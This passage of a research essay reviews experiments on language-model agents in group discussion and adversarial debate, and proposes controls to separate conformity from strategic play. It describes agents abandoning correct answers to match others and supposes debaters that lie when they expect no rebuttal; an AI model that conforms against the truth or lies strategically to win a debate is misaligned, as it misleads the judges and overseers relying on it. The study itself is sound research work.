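In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the majority answer before and after discussion in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered independently, then revised their answers in two parallel rounds, so no agent had an advantage from speaking early. Each of the five runs used 100 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

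On the test of common sense, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points, though some of these losses are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest loss on any test was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Discussion helped other groups, such as the one with one agent of each kind, whose accuracy on the same test rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

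A fall in the group's accuracy doesn't prove that any agent reasoned badly. If three agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the second and third instead copy the first, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 60% because the group has only one independent opinion.

But Wynn and colleagues also looked at individual agents and found that they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent that wanted to be right and weighed the others' answers correctly would not lose accuracy on average by reading them, so these agents misjudged how much to trust the others. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

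Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents to maximise their total payoff, with a fixed amount for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

This is evidence that the agents were not responding optimally to a reward for being right, and weaker evidence that they cared about agreement instead. The payoff was only a sentence in the prompt, and the original prompt had already asked for the most accurate answer. If the agents were already trying to be right but couldn't recognise a bad argument, naming a payoff would not help them. Xu and colleagues' instruction to be disagreeable worked better, perhaps because it told the strong model what to do with a conflicting answer.

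The cooperative results look more like conformity and sensitivity to where a text appears than like strategic play. Zhang and colleagues' result is the clearest case, because the agents wrote their first answers before the researchers arranged them, so they couldn't have adapted those answers to their positions. The adversarial result is harder to interpret, since a useful chance to reply, a judge's preference for the last word and the choice of sides would all favour the second debater.

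### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement to adversarial debate experiments is to assign the sides in advance, so that each side of every question goes first and second equally often against the same opponent. Researchers could then have the judge always read the same debater last, and vary whether that debater has read the opener's latest argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last debater wins 54% of the time without reading the opponent's latest argument and 62% of the time after reading it. The judge's preference for the last text would account for 4 of the 12 points above an even result, and the chance to reply would account for the other 8. Carro and colleagues couldn't swap the texts of their sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. Arguments can appear in either order if they are written independently.

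The opener's behaviour is better evidence of whether debaters think ahead, since even a useful reply doesn't show that they do. In the two-move debate, Alice opens with the truth because she expects Bob to challenge a lie. A language model that reasons the same way should lie more often when told that nobody will reply, provided that it can choose its answer and gains only by winning.

Tests of conformity can also change what agents expect while keeping what they have read the same. The answer-commitment debate that may end after two debaters gives exact predictions for such a test if the truth wins a tie and everyone knows that each debater very slightly prefers a wrong verdict. The second debater has read the first answer and learns how likely the debate is to end after its own turn.

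| First answer | Chance that the debate ends | Best response | Answer of an agent that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | False | True |
| True | 50% | True | True |
| False | 20% | False | False |
| False | 50% | True | False |

The first and last rows distinguish the two explanations. A strategic debater changes its answer when the chance of an early ending changes, whatever the first debater said, while a debater that only copies gives the same answer at both probabilities. Researchers would need to confirm that the debaters understood the rewards and knew the true answer, since a confused debater might also copy.

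None of these studies compared agents who knew the speaking order with agents who didn't, and none gave its agents private aims. Xu and colleagues left the order out of their prompts both when the strong model went first and when it went last, and an agent could still find its position by counting the answers already given. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each debater knew that its opponent was defending the other side. The false description of the judge didn't mislead debaters about each other.

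An experiment could use the three-debater version in which each debater privately prefers a right or a wrong verdict. After a true first answer, the second debater should lie if each rival has a 20% chance of preferring a right verdict, and tell the truth if that chance is 80%. An agent that copies the first answer would tell the truth in both cases.

Such a test might mislead if it relied on prompts alone, because training overrode the debaters' instructions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Models that conform before training may likewise stop once training penalises conformity. Running the same test before and after training would show whether their answers move towards the predicted best responses.
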